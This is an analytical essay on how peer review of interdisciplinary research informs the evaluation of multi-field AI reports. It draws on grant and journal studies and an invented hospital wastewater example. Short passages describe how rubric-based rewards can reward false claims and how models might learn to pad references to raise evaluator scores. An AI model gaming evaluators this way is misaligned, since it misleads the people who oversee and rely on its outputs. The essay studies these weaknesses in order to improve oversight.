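# What peer review of interdisciplinary research teaches about evaluating partly understood AI outputs

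## Judging work that one only partly understands

In peer review, researchers judge the work of other researchers, usually before a journal publishes a paper or a funder pays for a project. The practice assumes that reviewers know the subject roughly as well as the author does. This assumption is less likely to hold for interdisciplinary research, which combines concepts, methods or data from two or more fields. A reviewer trained in one of the fields may be able to check that part of the work closely and the rest hardly at all, but the editor or funder still wants a verdict on the whole.

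People who evaluate AI outputs now face a similar problem. AI models produce long technical reports that draw on several fields, and few readers know all of them well. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, say that even the best human experts know only a single narrow area. This is probably too strong, since some researchers work in two fields, but it describes most evaluators of most multi-field work. Scholars have studied peer review for decades, whereas the evaluation of AI outputs is a young subject, so it makes sense to look for lessons in the peer review literature.

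### The hospital report

In an invented example, a hospital asks an AI system whether to monitor its own wastewater for respiratory viruses. The system's forty-page report clearly recommends sampling the drains several times a week, sequencing the viral genetic material, and acting when a new variant appears. According to the report, the early warning will save more money than the programme costs. The argument needs genomics to identify variants in sewage, statistics to estimate how far the wastewater signal runs ahead of patient tests, and health economics to value each day of warning. The hospital sends the report to a genomicist, a statistician and a health economist, each of whom knows only one of these fields.

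For *Hospital wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 identifies intra-hospital dynamics of viral transmission* (2025), Annavajhala, Kelley and colleagues sampled wastewater from two sections of a New York hospital for nearly three years, sequenced the virus, and tested whether one week's wastewater helped to predict the next week's cases. It helped only weakly in one section, where a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1 was between 0.13 and 0.17, and more in the other, where it was between 0.41 and 0.45. Adding the previous week's case count raised the fit to about 0.85 in both sections, and in one of them the earlier wastewater reading then contributed nothing statistically significant. A statistician would want to know about a result like that, but a genomicist or an economist could easily miss what it implies.

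Sahakyan, Champredon and colleagues (2026), in *Economic evaluation of wastewater surveillance in Ontario, Canada*, modelled a provincial programme costing 15 million Canadian dollars a year. They assumed one outbreak per decade, similar to the first Omicron wave of COVID-19. By a common standard of 50,000 dollars per year of healthy life gained, the programme was cost-effective if it detected the outbreak at least three days earlier than ordinary surveillance, and it saved money if it did so at least ten days earlier. Suppose the AI report contains a sound model of the hospital's own costs that happens to give the same two thresholds.

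All three readers can judge some parts of the work on their content, but not others. In *Peer reviewers' dilemmas* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Wheelock and colleagues, 2022), a grant reviewer in the same position says that reviewers of multidisciplinary applications "only know one part of the project" and should leave the other parts to other people. That is sensible advice if those other people exist and only the parts need checking, but neither is true in the hospital case.

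The first question is whether the review includes people who understand the parts that a given reader doesn't. Sahakyan and colleagues assumed that, once the warning came, restrictions would cut transmission by 75%, but they caution that such effective measures may not be feasible over repeated outbreaks. If the AI report makes the same assumption, the savings it estimates depend on whether this hospital could get close to 75%, which is a question about infection control. None of the three readers works in that field. The economist accepts the figure as an input from another field, and the other two never reach it, so nobody who understands this part of the report has judged it.

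The other failure can occur even when every part has a competent reader. A cross-field claim is one whose truth depends on knowledge from two or more fields at once. The hospital report's claim that sequencing will give ten days of warning and therefore save money is an example. The genomicist confirms that the sequencing method is sound and that results normally take one to two weeks. The statistician confirms that the signal appears ten days before ordinary patient tests reveal an outbreak, counting from the day staff collect the sample. The economist confirms that ten days of warning would save money. All three are right, but the claim is false because the wait for results uses up some or all of the ten days. If results take seven days, the hospital has three days of warning. If they take fourteen, they arrive four days after the patient tests have revealed the outbreak. At best the programme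 is just about cost-effective, but it does not save money.

A reader can find the mistake by subtracting one number from the other, but the two numbers are in different specialists' sections. Similar mismatches occur in real wastewater testing. *Genomic surveillance of Canadian airport wastewater samples allows early detection* counts lead times from sample collection, but notes that sequencing took one to two weeks to report, which would have left less time to act. In the prison programme described in *Evaluation of wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in a prison population*, the laboratory measured the amount of virus within 24 to 48 hours, staff received the figures after a median of six days, and information about variants took three weeks. Remembering only that wastewater testing is fast would therefore mislead a reader about variants, though not about the amount of virus.

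Adding an infection-control specialist would deal with the 75% assumption, but it would not help with the ten-day claim unless somebody had the task of comparing the sections. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, Bammer (2016) makes the related point that grant reviewers from single disciplines are poorly equipped to judge how a project will combine its parts, which may be one reason why interdisciplinary proposals can fare worse.

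### How journals and funders review research

A journal editor reads each submission and either rejects it or invites outside researchers to review it. The reviewers write reports, the author responds and revises, and the editor decides. Usually the reviewers know who the author is but remain anonymous to the author. Many journals in the social sciences and humanities also hide the author's identity from the reviewers.

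The editor therefore has to match reviewers to the parts of a paper. Vesma (2026) surveyed 164 researchers at one British university and interviewed twelve of them for *Possibilities for the peer review of interdisciplinary research*. One editor reported typically sending fifteen or twenty invitations to get a couple of reviewers, and sometimes eighty or more, which leaves no room to match expertise closely. None of the ten interviewees who had worked as reviewers had received formal guidance on evaluating interdisciplinary work. Some told editors which parts they could not judge, but editors can ignore this. One reviewer collected opinions from colleagues in other fields, put them in the report and urged the editor to consult one of those colleagues. The editor only forwarded the comments to the authors and later published the paper, despite the reviewer's doubts. Vesma's sample is small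 and more than half of the interviewees had worked with her before, so these accounts show that such gaps occur, but not how often.

Grant review adds a panel, a group of reviewers who discuss proposals and score or rank them together. UKRI's *Review of peer review* (2023), a study for the main British public research funder, outlines the general process that funders use worldwide. Staff check that an application is eligible, two or three external experts review it, a panel ranks the applications from best to worst, and the funder's leadership approves the result. The details vary by funder. The MRC, the British medical research council, aims for three external reviews and may seek more for interdisciplinary applications. At the AHRC, its counterpart for the arts and humanities, the panel works from the external reviews and the applicant's reply and does not reassess the application itself.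 A part of the application that no external reviewer understood is therefore likely to reach the panel unexamined.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) put more weight on numbers. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the current procedure. At least three panel members write critiques of each application and score it from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. The panel generally discusses only the better-scoring half. After the discussion, every voting member gives a score, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages the scores. Many NIH institutes used to set a funding cutoff, called a payline, and usually funded applications that met it. NIH (2025) ended this reliance on paylines, and in August 2026 it proposed to stop releasing the final scores and report three broad categories instead. One of its reasons was that scores are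 estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability".

### How people and models evaluate AI outputs

The most direct way to evaluate an AI output is to ask a person to rate it or to choose the better of two outputs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses crowd workers from data-work platforms to make these choices. Crowd workers can label simple images, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) warns that non-specialists cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate.

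Specialists are the obvious alternative, but their reviews take time. For *GDPval*, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. This design works because each task belongs to one occupation, so a suitable expert exists. No single occupation would equip someone to judge the whole hospital report.

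A rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output, breaks the judgment into smaller pieces. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions of the kind that people put to AI research tools. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, with negative weights for errors. Some criteria concern synthesis, that is, whether an answer connects its sources or merely lists facts. The people who write a rubric may also understand its subject only partly. The "experts" who wrote these criteria had strong technical backgrounds and chose domains familiar to them, but they were not necessarily specialists in the subject of each question.

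Checking a long report against dozens of criteria is slow, so developers often use a model judge, an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of AI models. A model judge can choose the better of two outputs, score a single output, or answer yes or no for each criterion of a rubric (*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Its verdicts need checking against those of human experts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a strong model without special calibration agreed with the expert consensus far less than the calibrated system did, and repeatedly rewording its instructions did not close the gap. Agreement between two model judges is weak evidence that they are right, because both may differ from the experts.

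Developers also use such scores in training. In reinforcement learning, the training process adjusts a model so that outputs with high scores become more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of turning a rubric into a single reward:

r(x, y) = w₁·s(c₁, x, y) + w₂·s(c₂, x, y) + … + w_K·s(c_K, x, y)

Here x is the request, y is the output, c₁ to c_K are the criteria, s is the score on each criterion and w is its weight. A rubric for the hospital report might give a weight of 3 each to a sound sequencing method, sound statistics and a sound cost model, and a weight of 1 to clear writing (the weights are invented). The report would meet every criterion and score 10 out of 10 although its main conclusion is false, so training with this rubric would reward the mistake. If the rubric also required the report to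 count the warning time from the day the result arrives, with a weight of 5, the score would fall to 10 out of 15. A false cross-field claim lowers the score only if some criterion covers it, and whoever writes that criterion has to know that the claim depends on both fields.

### Three kinds of error in scores

Scores can be wrong in ways that call for different responses. They can be too high or too low on average, differ widely between evaluators of the same work, or put works in the wrong order. The table shows each error on its own for four invented reports, on a scale where higher is better.

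| Report | True merit | Too high on average | Scattered (readers 1 and 2) | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 6 and 10 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 9 and 5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 4 and 8 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 7 and 3 | 8 |

In the third column, every score is two points too high. A funder with money for two projects would still pick A and B, because the ranking is unchanged. But a hospital that acts on any report scoring 7 or more would accept all four reports when only two deserve it. The hospital in the example has only one report and nothing to rank it against, so it needs the score itself to be accurate.

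The two scattered readers are right on average about every report, but Reader 1 alone would put B first and D second. Averaging over more readers reduces scatter if their mistakes are independent, but it also hides how much they disagreed. NIH gives the example of one application that three reviewers score 3, 3 and 3, and another that they score 1, 3 and 6. After discussion, both can end with a final score of 30 (NIH multiplies the average by ten). The disagreement over the second application may well be informative, for instance if one reviewer understood a flaw that the other two could not see.

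In the last column, the average across the four reports is exactly right and every reader might give the same scores, but the ranking is reversed. A study that measures only average scores, or only agreement between reviewers, cannot detect this.

### Why true quality is seldom observed

The table has a column for true merit, which real studies almost never have. Research on journals mostly covers published papers. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* counts eight earlier studies of individual interdisciplinary papers. Five used only published papers, and the other three relied on indirect signals of what reviewers thought. If reviewers are harder on interdisciplinary papers, only the better ones reach print, and these may then attract many citations. A reader could conclude from the citation counts that interdisciplinary papers do well, when the cause is an unfairly high standard for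 publication. With grants, a rejected project often never takes place in its proposed form, so nobody learns what it would have produced. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, a study of how reviewers' knowledge affects their scores, lists the lack of any direct measure of application quality among its limitations.

AI-generated reports and recommendations are harder to check than the answer to a mathematical problem with a known solution. The usual yardstick is expert opinion, which is itself divided. In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, professionals agreed with one another in 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with them in 66%. The grader therefore comes close to matching a typical expert, but these figures don't measure how often either was right. Waiting for results is no easier. If there is one major outbreak per decade, the hospital might wait ten years to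 learn whether its monitoring worked, and even then it would not know what would have happened without it.

Studies of reviewers and of AI evaluators therefore tend to measure substitutes for quality, such as agreement with experts, and any comparison between the two settings has to rely on these. A reasonable test of whether a finding about reviewers will carry over to evaluators of AI outputs is whether its cause is present in both settings. The statistician's ignorance of sequencing times is the same whether a person or a model wrote the report, so missed cross-field claims are a good candidate. A reviewer's wish to see their own field win funding has no obvious counterpart in someone paid to compare two chatbot answers. It is less clear whether the effect of reputation carries over. Some grant reviewers look up unknown applicants online and count a strong record in their favour, using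 it as a proxy for quality they cannot judge directly. An AI report has no such author, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) raises the possibility that evaluators defer to a system because they believe it knows more than they do.

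## How interdisciplinary proposals and papers fare in large datasets

If reviewers tend to misjudge work that they only partly understand, interdisciplinary work might succeed less often than other work. Checking this requires data on both rejected and accepted work, which funders and journals rarely release, but two research teams obtained it. Among Australian grant proposals, those that mixed distant fields were less likely to win funding. Among papers sent to physical science journals, the result depended on whether they mixed fields in their topics or in their references.

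### Australian grant proposals

The Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme runs an annual national competition for basic research in every discipline, although most medical research gets funding elsewhere. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals the programme received from 2010 to 2014. In a typical year, between 15% and 20% of proposals succeed.

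They first needed a measure of how interdisciplinary each proposal was. Applicants' own descriptions are unreliable, since some researchers like the word "interdisciplinary" and others avoid it for fear of hurting their chances. But every applicant must also choose at least one of 1,238 field codes and give each chosen code a percentage. The codes form a tree in which "Phylogeny and comparative analysis", for example, is a branch of evolutionary biology, which is a branch of the biological sciences.

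The resulting measure, interdisciplinary distance, comes from ecology, where it describes the diversity of species in a place. It depends on how evenly the percentages are spread over the codes (balance) and how far apart the codes are on the tree (disparity). A proposal with a single code scores 0, and an even split between fields that are as far apart as possible scores 1. A project that is half biology and half art therefore scores higher than one that is half biochemistry and half genetics, or one that is 95% biology and 5% art. Further analyses suggested that both balance and disparity affect the chance of funding.

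The fitted relationship between distance and success is:

success = logit⁻¹(−1.355 − 0.403 × distance)

The function logit⁻¹ turns any number z into a probability by computing eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ). For a single-field proposal, at distance 0, z is −1.355, so the model predicts a 20.5% probability of funding. The probability falls to 17.4% at distance 0.5 and 14.7% at the maximum distance of 1, where z is −1.758. With so many proposals, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the pattern. Still, distance does little to predict the outcome of any one proposal, because most proposals fail whatever their distance.

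Bromham and colleagues looked for other explanations. Assessors did not seem to be marking interdisciplinary proposals down for having larger teams. Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, and team size was barely correlated with distance (0.09). Differences between institutions also explained little of the effect. The leading universities win more often and could have been submitting narrower proposals, but distance hardly differed between institutions, and accounting for institution only changed the slope from −0.40 to −0.39.

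Differences in success rates between fields are a more plausible explanation, but they can't be the main one. Suppose 30% of physics proposals and 10% of design proposals succeed (the numbers are invented). If a joint proposal had the average chance, 20%, working together would lower the physicists' chances and raise the designers'. But Bromham and colleagues compared 22 broad divisions of research and found that greater distance between a proposal's fields went with lower success in nearly all of them.

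They also searched the titles and summaries for words such as "interdisciplinary" and "cross-disciplinary". Proposals with these words had higher distance scores and lower success rates, which is some evidence that the measure captures what researchers mean by "interdisciplinary".

### Papers submitted to physical science journals

*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) studied 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals of the Institute of Physics Publishing between 2018 and 2022. It measured how interdisciplinary each manuscript's topic was separately from how interdisciplinary its references were. A paper on how air pollution affects exam results has an interdisciplinary topic, while a paper on a narrow question in optics may have interdisciplinary references, for instance if it borrows methods from computer science and biology.

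For the topic, they used subject tags that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, assigns automatically from information such as a paper's title and abstract. For the references, they used the tags of the works that the paper cites. One of the researchers checked the tags on 100 manuscripts by hand and judged 86% correct and just under 10% plainly wrong. Both measures use the same index:

I = 1 − Σᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ · pᵢ · pⱼ

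Here pᵢ is the share of field i and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of fields i and j, which is 1 for a field and itself. Suppose half of a paper's references are in physics and half in philosophy, and the similarity of these fields is 0.2. The sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.6, so the index is 0.4. For an even split between two fields with a similarity of 0.8, the index would be 0.1. If 90% of the references were in physics and 10% in philosophy, it would be about 0.14. Like the Australian measure, the index rises with both balance and disparity.

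Papers whose topics were more interdisciplinary by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between papers) were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted. Papers whose references were more interdisciplinary by the same measure were 0.9 points more likely to be accepted. Reviewers were 0.4 points less likely to recommend acceptance or revision when the topic was more interdisciplinary by this amount, and 0.7 points more likely when the references were. Xiang and colleagues point out that these differences are small, given how many researchers believe that journals penalize interdisciplinary work. The penalty on the topic is larger in the final decisions than in the reviews, which may mean that editors add to it.

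Papers with broad topics also tend to have broad references (the correlation is 0.56), so each measure partly hides the effect of the other. When Xiang and colleagues put both into one model, the coefficient for the topic went from −0.055 to −0.094 and the coefficient for the references from 0.040 to 0.089. These are on the same scale as z in the Australian equation. They then let the effect of the topic depend on the references:

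effect of topic = −0.096 + 0.042 × r

For a paper whose references are of average interdisciplinarity, each extra standard deviation of topic interdisciplinarity carries a penalty of 0.096. The penalty falls to 0.054 if the references are one standard deviation broader than average and rises to 0.138 if they are one standard deviation narrower. By Xiang and colleagues' own coefficients, the penalty reaches zero only when the references are about 2.3 standard deviations broader than average, which is probably true of few papers, though they say that papers with broad topics did no worse if their references were broad too.

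Xiang and colleagues mention two possible reasons why broad references help, but can't tell them apart with their data. A question that spans several fields may need knowledge from all of them, in which case papers with broad topics and narrow references really are weaker. Or editors may send such papers to reviewers from different fields, who each expect to see their own field cited.

Results also differed by type of journal. The publisher classes 10 of the 62 journals as interdisciplinary and lists another 18 under more than one subject. Broad topics and broad references were both associated with better outcomes at these 28 journals and with lower acceptance at the single-subject journals, although reviewers at the single-subject journals did not rate papers lower for broad references. Similarly, researchers found no penalty for interdisciplinary proposals in the European COST programme,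 which designed its review procedure with such proposals in mind.

This reversal makes it unlikely that reviewers have a fixed dislike of unfamiliar combinations. It also counts somewhat against the idea that papers with broad topics are weaker, because weaker papers should do worse everywhere. But if authors send their best interdisciplinary papers to interdisciplinary journals and the rest to whichever single-subject journal seems closest, the same pattern could appear without any difference in how journals evaluate papers.

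The dataset also omits many rejected papers, because OpenAlex lists them only if they later appeared elsewhere, for example as preprints. Rejected papers were 60.5% of all submissions but only 45.1% of those that Xiang and colleagues could analyse. If many of the missing papers had broad topics, the true penalty is larger than 1.2 points.

### Whether a lower success rate shows bias

Bromham and colleagues discuss two possible explanations for the Australian result. Assessors may misjudge interdisciplinary proposals, which are commonly believed to go to people poorly equipped to judge all their parts. The proposals may also differ in average quality, since collaborators from different fields have to spend time developing a shared language and their plans may be less focused. Neither this study nor that of Xiang and colleagues measures quality. Xiang and colleagues did account for authors'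 publication and citation records, but successful authors also write weak papers.

Part of the penalty on interdisciplinary proposals may be a penalty on novelty, because unusual combinations of ideas often cross fields. Researchers have found that reviewers in a medical grant competition rated novel proposals lower, but Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which journals judged novel papers more favourably.

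Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2019), in *Evaluation in Research Funding Agencies*, offer a useful distinction. A funder penalises a characteristic if applicants who have it are less likely to win. It is biased against the characteristic if those applicants are also more likely to produce successful research. Let D be the diversity of a team, f the value that the funder attaches to its proposal, and g the quality of the results. The funder is then biased against diversity if

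∂f/∂D < 0 and ∂g/∂D > 0

By this test, a funder is biased against diverse teams if more diversity lowers its valuation but raises the quality of the results. If diversity lowers both, the funder penalises diverse teams but is not biased against them. The test compares only the directions of the two effects, so a funder that reacts far too strongly to a small real weakness would count as unbiased.

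Banal-Estañol and colleagues applied the test to 17,835 applications to the British research council for engineering and the physical sciences, about a third of which won funding. Teams were less likely to win if the leader's publications were spread evenly over several fields. The number of fields alone made no significant difference, so a team led by a specialist who had occasionally published elsewhere was not clearly less likely to win. Teams also did worse if the other members had published in fields that were new to the leader.

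To measure later performance, they found the papers from grants awarded from 2005 to 2007 and counted a project as successful if its citations were in the top quarter. Teams whose members added more fields to the leader's own were more likely to succeed. By their definition this is evidence of bias, but it is weak, because their other measures of the mix of fields in a team did not significantly predict success. Much of the support for their broader conclusion, that the council was biased against diverse teams, comes from where the members had earned their doctorates, which is not a measure of interdisciplinarity.

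They found that the penalty on diversity shrank, and often disappeared, when the team leader was a full professor. But the leader's rank made no significant difference to how diversity affected later success. Assessors seem to have trusted unusual combinations of fields more when a prominent researcher proposed them, without clear evidence that those combinations worked out better.

As with published papers, comparisons of later performance can mislead if a stricter standard lets only the better interdisciplinary work through. *Risky Recombinations* (Ferguson and Carnabuci, 2017) studied patent applications, including failed ones, and found that the patent office was less likely to approve those that spanned several areas of technology. Correcting for this selection reduced the apparent effect of combining areas on an invention's later impact by about a third. Banal-Estañol and colleagues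 made a similar correction, so their result doesn't simply come from ignoring the unfunded teams.

However, a lower success rate and better later performance can occur together even if reviewers judge every proposal correctly. Suppose that a funder receives 100 specialist and 100 interdisciplinary proposals and funds everything with a quality above 5 (all numbers are invented):

| | Specialist | Interdisciplinary |
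|---|---|---|
| Quality of the proposals | 50 at 6, 50 at 4 | 25 at 9, 75 at 3 |
| Average quality of all proposals | 5 | 4.5 |
| Number funded | 50 | 25 |
| Average quality of funded projects | 6 | 9 |

If the quality of interdisciplinary proposals varies more, they could succeed half as often as other proposals, and the winners could do much better afterwards, without reviewers having made any mistake. This is a realistic possibility, since Xiang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the impact of interdisciplinary papers varied more. Banal-Estañol and colleagues say their data did not let them estimate the variation precisely. A better test would compare projects that reviewers had scored equally. If the interdisciplinary ones then did better, their scores were probably too low. But both grant studies used funding decisions, which don't show how reviewers scored each proposal.

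In *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative*, Fini, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) analysed 55,497 applications made in 2012 by Italian academics who wanted to become associate or full professors. Each candidate had to apply to a panel of senior academics in a particular discipline. Fini and colleagues measured how well candidates matched the discipline by the share of their papers that appeared in the journals where its senior members published. The penalty for multidisciplinary candidates was largest for those with the strongest records. This is evidence against the explanation that panels doubted these candidates' ability, since a strong record should have reassured them. The penalty was also larger in small disciplines and in those with their own distinctive journals. Fini and colleagues conclude that the panels were protecting the boundaries of their disciplines.

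This is good evidence that doubts about ability are not the whole explanation, at least when a panel decides who may join a discipline. But fit with the discipline is arguably a fair criterion there. Another caveat is that the study measures a candidate's record by adding up journal impact factors, which reflect how often researchers cite each journal. Citation habits differ between fields, so a high total from another field may be a poor guide to a candidate's strength in this one.

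### What happens to interdisciplinary researchers later

Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, studied researchers rather than proposals. They used data on 44,419 grants that the seven British research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018 to compare researchers funded by at least two councils with those funded by only one. They paired researchers with similar numbers of grants, grant sizes, team sizes, project lengths and institutional rankings.

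In 958 such pairs, the two groups produced roughly the same number of papers, but the cross-council researchers' papers received fewer citations in their first five years. Compared with other grants from the same council and year, their grants ranked about 3.4 percentile points lower in total citations. To study longer-term outcomes, Sun and colleagues formed 709 pairs who also had similar publication and citation records from 2006 to 2010. From 2011 to 2018, the cross-council researchers each won 0.23 more grants on average, and the value of their grants ranked about 3.4 percentile points higher.

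This does not necessarily contradict the Australian study, because Sun and colleagues had no data on rejected proposals and so could count grants but not calculate success rates. A researcher who wins three grants from twenty applications has more grants than one who wins two from eight, but a lower success rate (15% compared with 25%). Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the interdisciplinary researchers they studied may apply much more often, but think it more likely that these researchers become better at attracting funding.

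Later funding also does not show that reviewers had underrated the earlier work, because other reviewers decide who gets that funding. The comparison is selective too, since researchers count as cross-council only after two councils have funded them. Someone whose interdisciplinary proposals all failed would be in the single-council group or missing from the data. A researcher with money from two councils might be running two separate projects, neither of which combines fields.

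The lower citation counts are just as hard to interpret, because interdisciplinary papers may take longer than five years to gain recognition. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?*, a 2022 study of British research assessment, adds that citations are probably a poorer guide to the quality of interdisciplinary work, because people outside universities often determine its value. For example, a study that leads hospitals to change how they test their wastewater could be very useful but attract few citations.

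Another possibility is that interdisciplinary work does worse on average but produces more of the best results. That would fit both the lower citations here and the larger share of highly cited projects that Banal-Estañol and colleagues found for some diverse teams, but it is only a guess because the two studies define interdisciplinarity very differently. The penalty changes with the journal and with the rank of the team leader, so misjudgment probably explains some of it, though how much is unknown.

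### Using these results to evaluate AI outputs

The evidence doesn't justify giving interdisciplinary AI reports a few extra points to correct for the penalty. If the Australian proposals were weaker on average, a bonus would reward weakness, and even if assessors did underrate them, nobody knows by how much. A bonus would also raise the score of the hospital report from the invented example, whose claim about ten days of warning is false. Its readers were already too lenient, since they approved a report they should have questioned.

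Interdisciplinary distance is more useful for deciding who should evaluate a piece of work. Bromham and colleagues suggest that funders could use it to identify proposals that need special treatment, such as reviewers with experience in several fields. A developer could do the same with AI reports by tagging the fields in each report and sending high-scoring reports to a wider group of evaluators. But the measure only shows which fields are present and in what proportions. Three unrelated chapters on genomics, statistics and health economics would get the same score as the hospital report, whose main conclusion depends on all three fields.

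The result for references calls for some caution because, as Xiang and colleagues note, authors can easily add references to signal that they know a field. This is even easier for an AI model that can search the literature in seconds. If evaluators of AI reports also prefer broad references, and developers train models on their scores, the models may learn to cite widely whether or not the sources support the argument. The journal data don't show that this happens, but a developer could test for it by adding irrelevant references to a report and checking whether its score rises.

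Experiments of this kind are much easier with AI outputs than with research papers. Xiang and colleagues find it hard to imagine an experiment that randomly makes some manuscripts more interdisciplinary without changing anything else about them. But someone testing evaluators of AI reports could prepare two versions of the hospital report that differ only in how long the sequencing results take, one day or fourteen, and give each version to a different group of evaluators. The claim that the hospital gets useful warning is plausible if the results take one day and false if they take fourteen. If both groups gave similar scores, the evaluators would have missed the error, a failure we couldn't detect from acceptance rates alone.

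## A randomised medical grant competition in which outsiders gave higher scores

Success rates reflect both the quality of proposals and any misjudgment by reviewers. An experiment can separate the two by sending each proposal to randomly chosen evaluators, some of whom know the subject much better than others. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports such an experiment, run in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Evaluators tended to give higher scores to proposals further from their own work.

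### How the competition worked

The school asked for research ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150 proposals, each by a single author and about six pages long. The twelve best won $2,500 each and formed the basis of a second round, which offered $1 million in research grants. The experiment covers only the first round.

Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 evaluators from the university's faculty. About a third had published on the disease, another third had not but had written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no connection to it. Each evaluator received a random block of 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 pairs of evaluator and proposal, or about 14 scores per proposal. Evaluators rated the likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research" from 1 to 10 (best). They did not know who had written the proposals or who else was evaluating them, and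 the applicants did not know who the evaluators were. Reputation and group discussion therefore had little chance to affect the scores.

The main quantity of interest is intellectual distance, which is how little an evaluator's own field of work overlaps with the content being evaluated. Boudreau and colleagues measured it with Medical Subject Headings, a vocabulary of 26,579 terms that librarians use to index medical papers. A professional librarian gave each proposal about twelve of these terms, and the evaluators' own papers already had them. The overlap between a proposal and an evaluator is the cosine of the angle between their two lists of terms:

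overlap = Σₖ pₖeₖ / (√Σₖ pₖ² × √Σₖ eₖ²)

Here pₖ is 1 if the proposal has term k and 0 otherwise, and eₖ is the number of the evaluator's papers with that term. Suppose a proposal has the terms insulin, obesity, mice and gene expression. An evaluator with three papers on insulin and four on obesity has an overlap of 7/(2 × 5) = 0.7. An evaluator with three papers on insulin and four on heart surgery has an overlap of only 3/(2 × 5) = 0.3, so the distance is greater. Boudreau and colleagues turned the distances into percentiles, so their scale runs from the closest evaluator-proposal pair in this competition to the farthest.

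### Distance and scores

Evaluators who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher on average. Proposals were assigned at random, so the gap does not come from these evaluators receiving better ones. But the evaluators' fields were not randomly assigned, and researchers in other fields may be more generous scorers in general.

The continuous measure of distance avoids this problem. Scores rose by 1.10 points from the closest pairs to the farthest, and by 0.86 points after Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for how generous each evaluator was overall, so the same person was more lenient towards unfamiliar proposals. The effect is fairly large, given that the standard deviation of the scores was 2.6 points, or 1.7 after accounting for average differences between proposals and between evaluators. Scores rose steadily with distance, and nearly all evaluators showed the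 pattern to some degree.

Outsiders did not give more erratic scores. The estimated spread of scores was slightly smaller at greater distances, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

Boudreau and colleagues also ranked the proposals by the closest evaluator's score alone and compared this with the ranking by average score. A proposal's position differed by 31.8 places on average between the two rankings, whereas two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50. The 31.8-place difference doesn't reflect expertise alone, because one ranking uses one evaluator per proposal and the other uses about fourteen. Individual scores varied so much that picking one evaluator at random for each proposal would also have changed the ranking considerably.

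To check whether noise explained the difference, Boudreau and colleagues adjusted the closest evaluators' scores for personal generosity and for distance. If the difference had been mostly noise, this should have made the rankings more similar. Among the better proposals, it made them less similar. The researchers take this as a sign that specialists see subtle differences that the larger group misses. This is plausible, but the study has no independent measure of quality, so it can't show which ranking was more accurate.

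### Noise, private interest or missed flaws

Boudreau and colleagues consider three explanations for the effect of distance. One is that outsiders are less certain. Their scores should then scatter more widely around the same average, or perhaps fall below it if uncertain people score cautiously, but neither happened.

Another explanation is private interest. Evaluators might promote their own field because they benefit when it attracts money and attention, but then they would have scored close proposals higher. They might also mark down close proposals because they see the applicants as competitors. That would explain the lower average scores, but the effect should then be especially strong for the very closest proposals, or for those that are both close and highly novel. Boudreau and colleagues found neither pattern, and the effect of distance did not significantly depend on evaluators'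 seniority. The novelty and seniority checks are fairly weak, because their standard errors were about 1.1 and 0.7 points, so they could easily have missed differences as large as the distance effect.

Boudreau and colleagues favour a bounded rationality explanation, in which people judge as well as they can with limited knowledge and attention. On this account, specialists notice more than outsiders do, and much of what outsiders miss is flaws. An idea's appeal is often plain to any medical researcher, but it may take a specialist to see that the proposed measurement does not work in the relevant tissue. This explanation fits both the lower scores from specialists and the steady rise in scores as the reviewer's expertise gets further from the proposal's topic.

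The analysis uses scores, not lists of the flaws each evaluator saw, so the evidence that outsiders miss flaws comes mostly from ruling out two other possible explanations. One is that outsiders know they lack the expertise to judge and give proposals the benefit of the doubt. The other is that specialists see the same flaws as everyone else but take them more seriously. If outsiders were only giving the benefit of the doubt, a funder could subtract a point from their scores. If they are missing flaws, subtracting a point corrects the average but still leaves a badly flawed proposal with the same score as a sound one.

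### Reviewers who know the applicant

The experiment was unusual in hiding applicants' names, but the effect does not seem to depend on this. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications from an ordinary funding programme. Two reviewers who knew the applicant's identity assessed each application without discussing it. They scored its merit from 1 (best) to 5 and rated their own expertise on a similar scale. More expert reviewers were harsher, with a difference of 0.84 points between the lowest and highest expertise ratings in the data.

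This study is weaker evidence of cause and effect because the programme chose reviewers for their expertise. About 90% of them rated themselves as working at least in the general area of the application, so the data include few outsiders. Self-ratings may also reflect personality, since confident reviewers might also be harsh. Still, two very different studies found the same pattern, which is reassuring.

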